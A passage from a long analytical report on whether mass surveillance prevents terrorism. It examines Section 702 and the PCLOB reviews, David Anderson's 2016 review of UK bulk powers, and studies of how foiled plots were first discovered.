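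A newer example is travel vetting, in which the NSA checks foreigners who apply to travel to the United States against messages already collected under Section 702, looking for links to terrorism or, since 2024, drug trafficking. Nearly all of these people are innocent, so the base rate problem applies here too, although a link to a known target is much better evidence than an unusual pattern of behaviour. The NSA told PCLOB staff that the expanded checks gave it an "unparalleled" ability to spot such links. The staff's account of the checks does not include the number of people flagged or the share of flags that were correct, both of which are needed to judge that claim.

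Collection is still targeted, but an agency can search the collected data for almost anyone, so the limits on collection do not determine how widely the government uses the data.

### Thirty discoveries

For its 2014 report, the Board examined cases in which the agencies said Section 702 had helped against terrorism. In about 30 of them, Section 702 surveillance first led the government to a previously unknown terrorist or plot. In about 20 others, it supported an investigation already under way. The cases involved well over 100 arrests, by a rough count. Most concerned people and plots entirely outside the United States, and about 15 had some American connection.

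The agencies also chose the cases in this review, so the total of 30 may overstate the value of Section 702. But the same bias should have inflated the results for the telephone records, which had uncovered no plots and arguably one unknown suspect. The difference between the two programmes' results is therefore better evidence than either count alone.

When Section 702 was the initial catalyst, its contribution was also close to unique, because investigators did not already know about the person or plot. They might still have found out in time by other means. A realistic alternative to Section 702 is slower targeted collection, in which the government asks a judge to approve each foreigner separately. Separate approval might have been practical for the few hundred most important targets, and some of the 30 discoveries might have come from those targets anyway. It would have been much harder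 to get for hundreds of thousands of targets.

### Searching for Americans

The Board was more divided over its second report, in September 2023. All five members considered the programme highly valuable and wanted Congress to renew it. But the three Democrats also saw serious privacy risks, and the report and its 19 recommendations passed by three votes to two, according to IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*.

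The board's members disagreed mainly over searches for Americans. *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained* (Marquis, 2023) reported that the majority wanted the surveillance court to approve the search term before an agency could see the results. The majority would have exempted searches made with a victim's consent, which the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop saw as an answer to officials who feared delays in ransomware cases. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, replied that the majority's recommendations would make the programme "significantly less effective" at stopping terrorist attacks in the United States, according to The Washington Times (2023).

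Investigators use such searches mainly to find out whether an American is in touch with a foreign plotter, or whether an American person or company is a foreign hacker's victim. In a 2022 case, searches revealed that hackers had broken into utilities. Companies would presumably be glad to consent to searches like this, which can reveal break-ins they have not noticed. Consent is harder to get if investigators do not yet know which of several hundred companies the hackers have chosen.

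A 2023 case illustrates the other use. The FBI learned of an American who had researched infrastructure sites in the United States as possible targets for an attack. It repeatedly searched the Section 702 messages for him as he moved between communications platforms, and disrupted the potential attack less than a month after first identifying him. The case is good evidence that searches can help, but weaker evidence against requiring court approval, because the FBI already knew who he was and might have been able to persuade a judge. Deciding between the Board's two camps would require knowing how often approval would have come too late.

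The 2023 report said the FBI had "struggled" to give examples of searches having unique value in ordinary criminal investigations, according to a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. In 2024 Congress banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or disclose in a court case.

### Improper searches and the reforms

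The FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The 2023 report put the number of improper searches related to civil unrest between November 2020 and December 2021 in the tens of thousands. These episodes somewhat undermine the Board's earlier view that the programme was badly suited to political abuse, because the FBI could easily check thousands of protesters for foreign contacts, even though it could not use the programme to monitor a protester's whole life.

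Bad software design caused many of the errors. FBI staff often searched several databases at once, and the system included Section 702 messages unless they remembered to opt out. Another tool let them search a long list of names under a single justification. If two entries on a list of 50 failed the legal standard, auditors counted all 50 searches as improper, which inflated the totals.

In 2021, the FBI began requiring staff to opt in before their searches would include Section 702 data, and it later made them write a justification before each search for an American. The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 for two years made both rules permanent. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every such search in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every one afterwards.

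PCLOB staff published the number of search terms for Americans that each agency used:

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's total number of searches fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, although it rose by a third in the last of those years. The fall looks even larger when measured from 2021. The FBI originally reported 3.4 million searches for that year and later revised the figure to 2.97 million, according to Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023). But one employee ran most of them, in a few very large batches, to look for possible victims of a Russian hacking campaign, so the number of searches is a poor measure of abuse.

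The audits are more informative. They found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed all the rules in the year after the 2024 law took effect. At around 5,500 searches a year, about 75 would be improper, compared with tens of thousands in the past. Earlier error rates came from samples of field offices, so they can't be compared exactly, but the improvement is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

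An audit can confirm that someone filled in the form and had a plausible reason for the search, but it is less able to detect a change in which people the FBI takes an interest in. Searches about politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that operational need and better training explained the increase, but had not formally studied it.

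The 2026 staff report also raised the opposite worry, that agents now search too little. Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of punishment for honest mistakes might be discouraging searches. This is plausible, but the evidence was anecdotal, and neither the department nor the FBI had systematically analysed the decline in searches.

The FBI's searches fell by 95% between 2022 and 2024. This created a rough experiment, but reviewers missed the opportunity to compare the number of useful leads before and after. If the FBI kept finding about as many real threats, most of the earlier searches had been unnecessary, but if it found far fewer, the reforms may have caused it to miss threats. Congress would have learned much more from this comparison than from the compliance rate.

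### The 2026 staff report

PCLOB staff issued their report on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. They concluded that the programme made the country safer. Their most prominent statistic was that 59% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information from the NSA in 2024, and 63% in 2025.

The briefing figure measures how widely officials use Section 702 material and does not directly measure attacks stopped. It also depends on how many sources an article has. Section 702 contributed to 24% of the NSA's intelligence reports in both years. If an article drew on four NSA reports picked at random, the chance that at least one contained Section 702 material would be 1 − 0.76⁴, or 67%. The briefing figure could therefore be this high even if the briefing writers had no special preference for the material.

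The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, testified that Section 702 was responsible for 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons and 90% of its successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. These figures come closer to measuring outcomes, but it is unclear from them what counted as a success or whether other sources contributed just as much.

The individual cases are more persuasive. Section 702 information helped uncover an Islamic State-inspired plot to attack a high-profile concert in Europe, and foreign police arrested the plotters. It also showed that Iranian hackers had researched a former senior American official, whom the FBI then warned, and revealed Chinese efforts to hack an American transport hub. If the concert case happened as described, the surveillance may have saved many lives.

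However, the public descriptions are only a sentence or two long and come mostly from the agencies. PCLOB staff wrote that they had seen examples of "unique value", but the details are largely classified. In 2014 the Board published enough about the telephone records for outsiders to follow its reasoning on Zazi and Moalin, but only people with a clearance could do the same for the concert plot.

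Readers also have less reason than before to trust the reviewer. The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, which left Williams, one of the two members who dissented in 2023, as the only member. No quorum voted on the 2026 report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nextgov that it was "not a real PCLOB report", and Senator Ron Wyden and the American Civil Liberties Union made similar objections. A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules that the full Board adopted in October 2024. The Board had also approved the project that December, when it still had a quorum.

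These doubts matter more for some findings than for others. The full Board had already concluded in 2023 that Section 702 made the country safer, and its Democratic majority had no obvious wish to please the agencies. The audit figures come from the Justice Department. A second opinion would have been most useful on the concern that the FBI searches too little, because that concern matches what Williams had argued in dissent and no one was left on the Board to disagree.

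### The law expires

Congress moved the deadline from 20 April to 12 June 2026 but could not agree on a longer extension, partly because of an old dispute over whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that Democratic support then collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgage policy, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected a short extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired for the first time since 2008.

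The surveillance continued because the court approves it a year at a time. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explained that an existing approval remains valid even if the law behind it lapses. Companies must therefore keep handing over messages until 17 March 2027, although some lawmakers feared that a company might go to court and stop complying before then. Because collection never stopped, we cannot learn from the months after June how the country would fare without it.

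As of 20 November 2026, Congress had not renewed the law. Some supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Twenty-seven advocacy groups opposed using the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Most of this argument concerns the rules for searching Americans' messages. Wyden, the programme's best-known critic in the Senate, says he wants a version that protects both liberty and security.

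### Why it found more than the telephone records

The NSA used both programmes against the same terrorist groups, but under Section 702 it started with a reason to watch a particular person instead of storing nearly everyone's records. For terrorism targets, that reason was usually some evidence of involvement, so the base rate of involvement was higher among them and their correspondents than in the general population.

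Targeting probably doesn't fully explain the success, because Section 702 also collected the content of messages. Zazi's questions about explosives gave analysts much more reason to hurry than a bare record that he had emailed the courier would have. But analysts can read only a limited number of messages, so they need some way, such as targeting, to choose which ones.

Targeted collection also needs another source to identify the first target. A plotter who never contacts a target will not appear in the data, however carefully analysts search it. British agencies argue that bulk interception can help find such people, and Anderson was able to test that claim against their classified files.

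## The UK review of bulk powers

In May 2016 the British government asked David Anderson to examine whether its intelligence agencies had a good operational case for collecting data in bulk. Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, which would put four bulk powers on a clearer legal footing, and the opposition had pressed for an independent review of them. Anderson's report, delivered in August, is the strongest endorsement of bulk collection by any independent review. He concluded that the three powers already in use had a proven operational case, and that other methods could not have replicated their contribution in the great majority of the cases he studied.

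### The four powers

Three agencies use these powers or hoped to. GCHQ intercepts communications, MI5 deals with threats inside the country, and MI6 gathers intelligence abroad.

| Power | What it provides | Users in 2016 | Operational case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Messages and metadata copied from internet cables, mainly to find overseas communications | GCHQ | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Metadata from communications companies, including on domestic calls and messages | MI5, GCHQ | Proven |
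| Bulk personal datasets | Lists of people, such as passport and electoral registers | MI5, MI6, GCHQ | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Data from hacked devices and networks, mainly overseas | None | Distinct but unproven |

For bulk interception, GCHQ taps a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 links that carry the world's internet traffic. It then sorts the traffic in two ways. Known-identifier matching compares messages almost instantly with a list of targets' telephone numbers and email addresses, keeps the matches and discards the rest. Complex querying covers far fewer links, but GCHQ stores a filtered selection of their traffic, which analysts search using combinations of three or four criteria. These searches can reveal plotters who have never contacted a known target and whom Section 702 surveillance would therefore miss. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used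 data from bulk interception.

Bulk acquisition is the closest British equivalent of the US telephone records programme. GCHQ had used it since at least 2001 and MI5 since 2005, but the government did not admit this until November 2015. MI5 could also ask individual companies for similar records, which the law could require those companies to keep. The case for bulk acquisition therefore depends on what the agencies gain by having the records in one database.

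Bulk personal datasets mostly help the agencies identify people from fragments of information, such as part of a name. MI5 used them to pick out one extremist from about 27,000 candidates. The agencies also used them to confirm partial identities on 20,000 Islamic State registration forms.

Bulk equipment interference means hacking many devices before knowing which belong to suspects. GCHQ wanted this power because encryption was making intercepted messages harder to read. GCHQ had never used the power, so the evidence consisted of hypothetical examples and two real hacking operations against extremists in Syria that a narrower warrant would have covered. Anderson accepted that GCHQ would probably face situations in which nothing else would work. But he urged "very considerable caution", partly because hacking on this scale could do lasting damage to devices and networks. GCHQ's files recorded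 several operations that had accidentally made a target's computer fail.

### How Anderson tested the agencies' claims

Anderson needed colleagues who could read highly classified files. Security clearance usually takes about six months, so he chose three people who already had it. Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering. Gordon Meldrum had run intelligence at the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had represented the interests of terrorism suspects in secret hearings, where her job was to challenge the government's intelligence.

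The team examined about 60 case studies and questioned some 85 intelligence officials. They compared many of the agencies' accounts with reports written at the time. They also asked the people involved whether a targeted warrant, an informant or a request to a telephone company would have worked as well. Anderson put the burden of proof on the agencies and did not assume that earlier favourable reviews were right.

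The agencies also gave him many of the internal papers he had asked for, unredacted, and some described failures. According to a 2016 MI5 discussion paper, targeted requests for metadata could not match the depth or pace of bulk data.

However, the agencies had chosen the case studies and had little idea how often their searches failed. Managers said that if one search didn't produce an answer, analysts would try others until they succeeded. Anderson suspected that the agencies had never felt a need to measure bulk interception's failure rate because it seemed so obviously useful to them. MI5 made 20,042 applications to search its bulk acquisition data in 2015, whereas the 25 published case studies on that power cover about a decade. The case studies can show that the data sometimes mattered a great deal, but not how often.

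### Two terrorist plots

In the most impressive published case, from 2015, GCHQ was looking for new phones used by people it knew were plotting attacks in Britain. Its analysts found a new number by searching intercepted metadata. They then traced that phone's contacts, and the contacts of each further phone they discovered, using intercepted data and records from British companies. This led them to a group who appeared to be working together on an attack. The content of the group's messages and more targeted surveillance showed that they had almost finished preparing, and the police stopped them in the final hours.

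Investigators had no other leads, and GCHQ staff said that none of the phones would necessarily have looked suspicious by itself. The bulk data showed the pattern of contacts between the phones quickly enough for the police to act.

The case also illustrates why bulk data is useful when a suspect changes phones. Investigators cannot ask a company for the records of a number they don't know. If they have everyone's records, they can look for a new number with a similar calling pattern, such as calls to the same people. Without bulk data, they could request the records of all the suspect's known associates and look for an unfamiliar number, but this takes longer and fails if he calls someone they have not identified.

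The other plot dates from 2009. GCHQ and MI5 were investigating possible overseas links of a terrorist cell that police had broken up in Britain. GCHQ searched intercepted metadata for patterns of behaviour that suggested someone was planning an attack, and found an email address in contact with someone in Britain. The emails revealed more members of the network and details of their plan, and the authorities arrested the contact in Britain and several associates. GCHQ said it would not have found the address without bulk data. Anderson was satisfied that this had averted a real threat of mass casualties.

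This is evidence against Jonas and Harper's view that searching for patterns cannot find terrorists. But GCHQ was following up a known cell, not searching the whole population for unusual behaviour, so the base rate was probably much higher than usual. Analysts also read the emails before anyone made an arrest. The method was closer to the staged screening that Kim Taipale had recommended to the US Senate.

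Both accounts are only a few paragraphs long and include no names. Outsiders cannot check them against court records or news reports, as they can with the Zazi case, and have to rely on Anderson's team.

### Malware on a national network

Bulk data is particularly useful in cyber defence. In one case, banks and other financial institutions had identified sophisticated malware, run by a criminal gang overseas, as a potential threat. GCHQ searched its bulk data for traces of the malware and found it on a nationally important British computer network. It also found the infrastructure the gang was using to spread and control the malware. GCHQ warned the network's users and checked that their new defences were working. Police later arrested members of the gang.

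The financial institutions already knew that the malware existed. The bulk data showed where else it had spread and who was controlling it. A commercial antivirus company might have blocked the attack on its own customers, but it could not have seen the threat to the whole country or warned victims who had not bought its product. GCHQ estimated that 60% of the victims it identified had not known they had been targeted.

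Malware is also much easier to look for than a terrorist plot. Once analysts have a sample, they can search for the same technical traces elsewhere, and a computer's owner can check whether they were right. GCHQ was dealing with more than 200 cyber incidents a month, which gave it plenty of examples to learn from. The search also intrudes little on privacy, because finding malware rarely requires anyone to read a message. Anderson found it hard to see more than a theoretical intrusion.

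GCHQ said that bulk data had been the only means of discovering 95% of the cyberattacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016. This figure excludes attacks that the agencies missed and those that only private companies found, so it mostly describes how the agencies find attacks and doesn't measure what share of all attacks they find.

### Identify, understand, act

At the start of the review, Anderson asked the agencies to agree on a description of their work, so that he could judge their claims against it. They divided it into three stages:

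- **Identify:** turning an initial clue into a recognised threat or a named person.
- **Understand:** learning enough about that person's contacts and plans to decide how much attention they deserve.
- **Act:** using the results, for example to make arrests, recruit an informant or write an intelligence report.

Of the 25 published cases on bulk acquisition, seven mainly concerned identifying someone, nine understanding a threat, and nine taking action, though these stages often overlap. MI5 managers found the data most useful early on, when they had many leads and needed to find out quickly who was behind them. In 2014, for instance, someone telephoned a threat to a foreign embassy in London. MI5 used bulk data to identify the caller as a known hoaxer, which spared the police and the embassy unnecessary disruption.

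The managers also said that once it was clear they had to stop a terrorist, they would always find the resources to do so, even without bulk data. This suggests that losing bulk acquisition would most harm investigations of people who do not yet look dangerous enough to justify a large effort, one of whom might turn out to be an attacker.

Bulk interception more often led directly to action in the published cases. When an armed group kidnapped several people in Afghanistan, GCHQ began with no intelligence about them. It used intercepted metadata to locate the hostages within 72 hours, and then learned from the content of the kidnappers' communications that the hostages were in imminent danger. British forces rescued them. Anderson thought it highly likely that at least one hostage would otherwise have died before a rescue attempt. Arranging targeted interception there would have been impractical,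 and an informant, even if one existed, would probably have been too slow.

Bulk personal datasets mostly helped to identify people and learn more about them. MI6 said it could recruit informants without the datasets, as it had for many years, but the work would be slower and riskier. The usual alternative is to send an existing informant to confirm someone's identity, which can take weeks and put the informant in danger.

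The agencies also argued that bulk data can protect privacy. In 2014 MI5 used it to identify a phone belonging to a dissident Irish republican, whom police later arrested while he was committing a terrorism-related offence. MI5 could otherwise have found the phone only by gathering information about many other people's phones. This is an advantage if the bulk database already exists, but a weaker argument for creating one, because the database holds the records of those people and of millions of others.

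### What the review did not decide

The government asked Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, to review only the operational case for the powers. In *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), an online summary of his findings, he emphasised that nobody had asked him whether the powers were desirable or what safeguards they needed. Those questions, including whether the benefits were proportionate to the loss of privacy, were for Parliament. He warned in the full report that if every useful power automatically became law, "that way lies a police state".

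He did not compare bulk collection with other ways of spending the money either, such as hiring more armed police or protecting likely targets. Bulk collection could therefore be very useful and still save fewer lives than another measure that costs the same.

Liberty (2016), a British civil liberties group, criticised Anderson for assessing the "utility" of the powers rather than whether they were necessary. Human rights law requires secret surveillance to be strictly necessary, and Liberty argued that almost any surveillance power has some use. A minister had promised in writing that the review would address whether the powers were necessary, but that word did not appear in the terms of reference.

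He explained that he had avoided the word "necessary" because people might take it to include proportionality, which was outside his remit. Liberty was right that he did not apply the legal test. But as well as asking whether the powers were useful, he looked for less intrusive alternatives, which is an important part of judging necessity.

Liberty also objected to the speed of the review and the choice of reviewers. Anderson reported on four powers two months after the government announced the review, while the American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board spent more than six months on one. Two of his three advisers had held senior posts in intelligence or law enforcement, and he had already endorsed bulk interception in 2015. Anderson said he was "not too proud" to change his mind, and that without Nowill's rare knowledge of GCHQ's secret systems the team could not have challenged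 its technical claims. A former insider knows which questions to ask but may share the agency's assumptions, and a longer review would have allowed time to give security clearance to people without such ties.

The most specific dispute was over Liberty's proposal that GCHQ keep tapping cables but filter the traffic for particular targets before storing anything. Liberty complained that Anderson had ignored this idea. However, GCHQ's known-identifier matching already works in much the same way, holding other people's traffic only briefly. Anderson said in a footnote that it was unclear whether Liberty objected to this matching.

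The disagreement is therefore about complex querying, which requires GCHQ to store messages or metadata from people who are not targets. Anderson found that both methods produced valuable results, but the published cases do not specify which method GCHQ used. The pattern analysis in 2009 probably required complex querying, but for most of the other cases it is unclear whether Liberty's proposal would have been enough.

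In its earlier submission to the review, Liberty had also suggested targeted ways to get the same results, such as tracing the contacts of known suspects or checking a suspect's bank records to see whether he had bought a new phone. Anderson replied that tracing contacts fails if the new suspect has not been in touch with a known one, or if they have switched to a different means of communication. He said searching bank records would be much slower and might not reveal the phone. On cyber defence, Liberty favoured stronger encryption and better security standards. Anderson answered that existing defences had not kept the gang's malware off the national network. This is true, but it doesn't show whether investing more in those defences would prevent more attacks than bulk interception does.

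William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, disputed the agencies' claim that more data helps. He told Parliament that bulk collection buries analysts in useless material and had cost lives. David Wells, a former GCHQ officer, compared bulk collection to Google, which searches a huge number of pages but usually puts a good answer near the top. After seeing GCHQ's filters at work, Anderson sided with Wells, although he agreed with Binney that the agencies should discard irrelevant data as early as possible.

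### Could software replace bulk collection?

A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2015 that software could not fully replace bulk collection, because software cannot recover past communications that nobody kept.

The committee identified three partial substitutes, each with a drawback, as Anderson recounts:

- Agencies could search data left over from earlier targeted collection, but it might not include the right people.
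- They could search records held by private companies, if the companies had kept them and could supply them quickly.
- They could use other sources, such as informants, though the committee did not investigate the full range of these.

It also recommended better controls on how analysts use bulk data, to protect privacy and make auditing easier. The argument about the past is sound, but it doesn't show how often old data changes the result of an investigation. Anderson's case studies offer some evidence on that, though the agencies selected the cases.

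Searching companies' records is the most promising substitute for bulk acquisition. The bill provided for a "request filter", software that would run one query across several companies' databases and return only the relevant results. If it worked as well as a single database, the agencies would have much less reason to keep their own copy of everyone's records. When Anderson asked the officials responsible, they had not begun to design it, and he doubted that it would fully match a single database.

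He expected his findings to become outdated. Encryption was already making bulk interception slightly less valuable outside cyber defence, and a good request filter could weaken the case for bulk acquisition. His only recommendation was for a panel of independent technical experts to advise ministers and the new surveillance regulator on such changes. Parliament passed the bill in November 2016.

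### Why British and American reviewers reached different verdicts

Anderson found GCHQ's known-identifier matching valuable and thought it very similar to Section 702 surveillance, which the American Board had also found valuable. The two reviewers differed over large databases of metadata. The Board found that the US telephone records had made no concrete difference to any investigation of a threat to the United States, while Anderson called bulk acquisition "crucial in a variety of fields". He did not dispute the Board's finding but argued that it did not apply to Britain.

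The British data was probably richer than the American data. The NSA collected records of telephone calls, but not the locations of mobile phones. American officials told *The Washington Post* in 2014 that the agency was getting less than 30% of the country's call data, partly because people were switching to mobiles. British bulk acquisition could also cover emails, texts and locations, although the government would not reveal exactly what it collected.

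The British agencies also used the data for more purposes than the NSA did. NSA analysts could only trace contacts from suspected terrorists' numbers, about 300 of them in 2012, whereas British analysts could run more complex searches and also look for spies and weapons smugglers. In 2015 GCHQ identified 141,251 numbers, addresses and other identifiers of interest that contributed directly to an intelligence report. MI5 also owned a database and was the main investigator of domestic terrorism. The NSA had to pass leads to the FBI, which often already had the same information.

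Finally, the reviewers used different standards. Anderson asked whether a power had made a significant contribution at any of the three stages, and counted it in the power's favour if the alternatives were slower, costlier, riskier or more intrusive. The Board asked whether the programme had changed the outcome. By Anderson's standard, some of the 12 American cases might have counted as successes, such as those where the records helped investigators rank urgent leads.

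Many of the British cases might not have met the Board's standard. The published accounts of bulk acquisition that discuss an alternative mostly describe one that would have taken more time or staff, or intruded on more people. After the failed car bombings in London and the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007, for example, MI5 used bulk data to establish within hours that the same people were responsible for both. The speed was valuable because the police urgently needed to know whether another attack was coming, but the published account does not mention a further attack that the data helped to prevent. MI5 also said that bulk data had played "a significant part" in disrupting all seven British attack plots since November 2014, which is much like the American agencies' claim to have "contributed" to 54 successes.

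The difference in standards does not explain everything, though. If GCHQ's account of the 2015 plot is accurate, bulk data changed the outcome, and none of the 12 American cases comes close to that. But GCHQ found the plotters by combining company records with intercepted data, so the case is better evidence for the two powers together than for bulk acquisition alone.

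## How terrorist and biological plots have been discovered

Reviews of a surveillance programme look for plots it helped to stop. Other researchers have collected known plots and examined what first brought each one to the authorities' attention. In the United States, the first lead has usually come from an informant, a detective or a member of the public, and only occasionally from an intercepted message.

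### Counting first leads

The best-known count was published in January 2014, during the debate over the NSA's telephone records programme. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), from the Washington think tank New America, examined 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism crimes since September 2001, or whom the authorities had killed before they were charged. All were linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. The study used court records and news reports to determine what had started each investigation.

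| What started the investigation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or others, but not the NSA | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| Suspect publicised his own extremism | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA surveillance under Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
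| NSA bulk telephone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |
| Nobody stopped the plot before a violent incident | 12 | 5.3% |

Conventional methods (the first six rows) started 60% of the investigations. The four people in the telephone records row are Basaaly Moalin and his co-defendants, so that row represents a single case. Bergen and colleagues noticed that the FBI did not start tapping Moalin's telephone until two months after the NSA's tip, which makes it hard to argue that the database's speed mattered.

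The 62 unclear cases are a large gap, but even if NSA surveillance had started all of them, it would account for 35% of the total, well behind conventional methods.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) counted plots instead of people and included every ideology. It found 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 that aimed to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. Eighteen reached the execution stage, and the authorities foiled the other 68. The first clue to a foiled plot came from federal law enforcement in 20 cases, the public in 20, state or local police in 15, and intelligence work in 13.

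Most of these clues needed little interpretation. In 29 of the 68 cases, the authorities learned of a specific plot, usually because a member of the public reported it or because the plotter unknowingly tried to recruit an informant or undercover agent. Another 12 plots came to light while police were investigating other crimes. In half of those cases, the crime was one that plotters often commit to prepare for an attack, such as robbery or counterfeiting. This gives some support to Kim Taipale's idea of looking for the steps that lead up to terrorism, although here detectives found the connection through ordinary work. Linking separate investigations or intelligence records, which is what people call "connecting the dots", triggered a full investigation in only three cases.

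A newer and much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 extremist crimes and plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021. Among foiled plots to kill or injure at least four people, community tips alerted the police in 33% of cases, informants and undercover agents in 25%, and separate criminal investigations in 14%. Social media and tips from family or friends each accounted for about 10%, and police surveillance for 2%.

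Public tips accounted for an even larger share of foiled plots in a collection of 640 mass attacks, plots and false alarms from 1995 to 2020, compiled by the research organisation RAND. *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, a summary from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, says that public reporting prevented almost two-thirds of the foiled plots. But the collection includes many planned school shootings, which other pupils are well placed to hear about, so the share may be lower for terrorism.

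The public can help to uncover plots because many attackers reveal their plans beforehand, which researchers call leakage. The research organisation CNA (2024) reports relatively high levels of leakage before mass shootings, assassinations and domestic terrorism. In January 2006, a group of men asked an electronics shop in New Jersey to copy a video of themselves firing weapons and chanting to a DVD. An employee watched it and called the police the next day. The FBI then placed two informants in the group, which was planning to attack the Fort Dix army base, and arrested the men 15 months later. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) uses the case to illustrate how such plots are usually stopped. Of the 89 domestic plots that Dahl found the authorities had thwarted, tips, informants or undercover agents helped to stop 66, and intercepted communications helped to stop 11.

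Someone who works alone and tells nobody is harder to find. In Strom and colleagues' data, nearly 30% of plots by lone individuals were carried out, compared with 16% of other plots. Monitoring messages does little to find someone who sends none, but it may help find those who talk to strangers online. In Europe, police got their first lead on many recent jihadist plots by teenagers from public posts, which they can find without access to anyone's private messages.

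### What the counts miss

These studies depend on public records, which are least complete for secret methods. Bergen and colleagues noted that the Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to conceal the role of a unit that analysed metadata, so some cases that look like ordinary police work may have begun with surveillance. Public records can also overstate the role of surveillance. Much of what the public learns about foiled plots comes from leaks and intelligence officials, and the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots the untapped data resource* warns that states may manipulate this information to justify their countermeasures.

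The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, reached much the same conclusion as New America about the telephone records. The government also had little apparent reason to hide a major success while it was fighting to save the programme. The two sources are harder to compare on Section 702, because most of the discoveries that the Board credited to it were abroad and so fall outside New America's table.

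That supports one of the objections in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (Wittes, 2014). Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, argued that American criminal cases were the wrong place to look for a foreign intelligence agency's achievements, because a successful NSA operation might disrupt a plot overseas and never lead to an American trial. This is a good reason not to use New America's 4.4% as a measure of Section 702. It is a weaker defence of collecting telephone records, which the government did largely to find plotters inside the United States.

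Wittes also objected to counting only first leads. He pointed out that after a bombing, telephone records might show whether the bombers had foreign contacts or accomplices still at large, even though the records did not start the investigation. In half of the foiled plots in *Building on Clues*, investigators had to follow up the first clue before they had enough evidence to open a full investigation. A method could therefore be useful in many investigations while starting very few of them.

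Informants create a different problem, because they can help bring about the plots they reveal. Dahl observes that defendants typically claim entrapment. Some of them would probably never have attempted an attack without an informant's encouragement, and counting those cases as successes overstates how many real threats were stopped.

The counts also leave out people whom surveillance deterred. Plotters themselves called off only nine of Dahl's 176 unsuccessful plots, but he thought such cases might seem rare only because outsiders seldom hear of them. He also didn't compare the unsuccessful plots with successful attacks. Police may have had informants close to some of the successful attackers too, so his figures cannot show how reliably informants prevent violence.

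Despite these problems, the studies agree that tips and informants are important, and secrecy probably doesn't fully explain that finding. Often someone had already noticed the attackers, which weakens the case for monitoring everyone.

### Suspects the authorities already knew

Strom and colleagues found earlier clues that might have prevented seven of the 18 plots that were carried out. In four cases the authorities failed to pursue or share the clue properly, and in the other three the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision.

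Two of the failures came in late 2009. Surveillance had collected emails between Nidal Hasan, an army officer, and a radical cleric, but the FBI read them and wrongly concluded that Hasan was writing to him for a research paper. Hasan then shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas. A few weeks later, on Christmas Day, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner, although his father had warned American officials about his extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. The White House (2010) blamed human errors and "a series of systematic breakdowns" for the failure to stop him.

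Britain had a similar experience on a larger scale. Between March and June 2017, four attacks in London and Manchester killed 36 people. MI5 and the police reviewed their own handling of the cases, and the government asked David Anderson, who had reviewed the bulk powers a year earlier, to assess those reviews independently. His public report appeared in December 2017.

MI5 already had files on three of the six attackers. Khalid Masood, who attacked Westminster, and Salman Abedi, who bombed a concert in Manchester, were former suspects whose cases MI5 had closed. MI5 was actively investigating Khuram Butt, who led the London Bridge attack, but had twice suspended the investigation because it needed the staff elsewhere. Butt's brother-in-law had reported him to the police anti-terrorism hotline in 2015, but the report never reached the officers investigating him.

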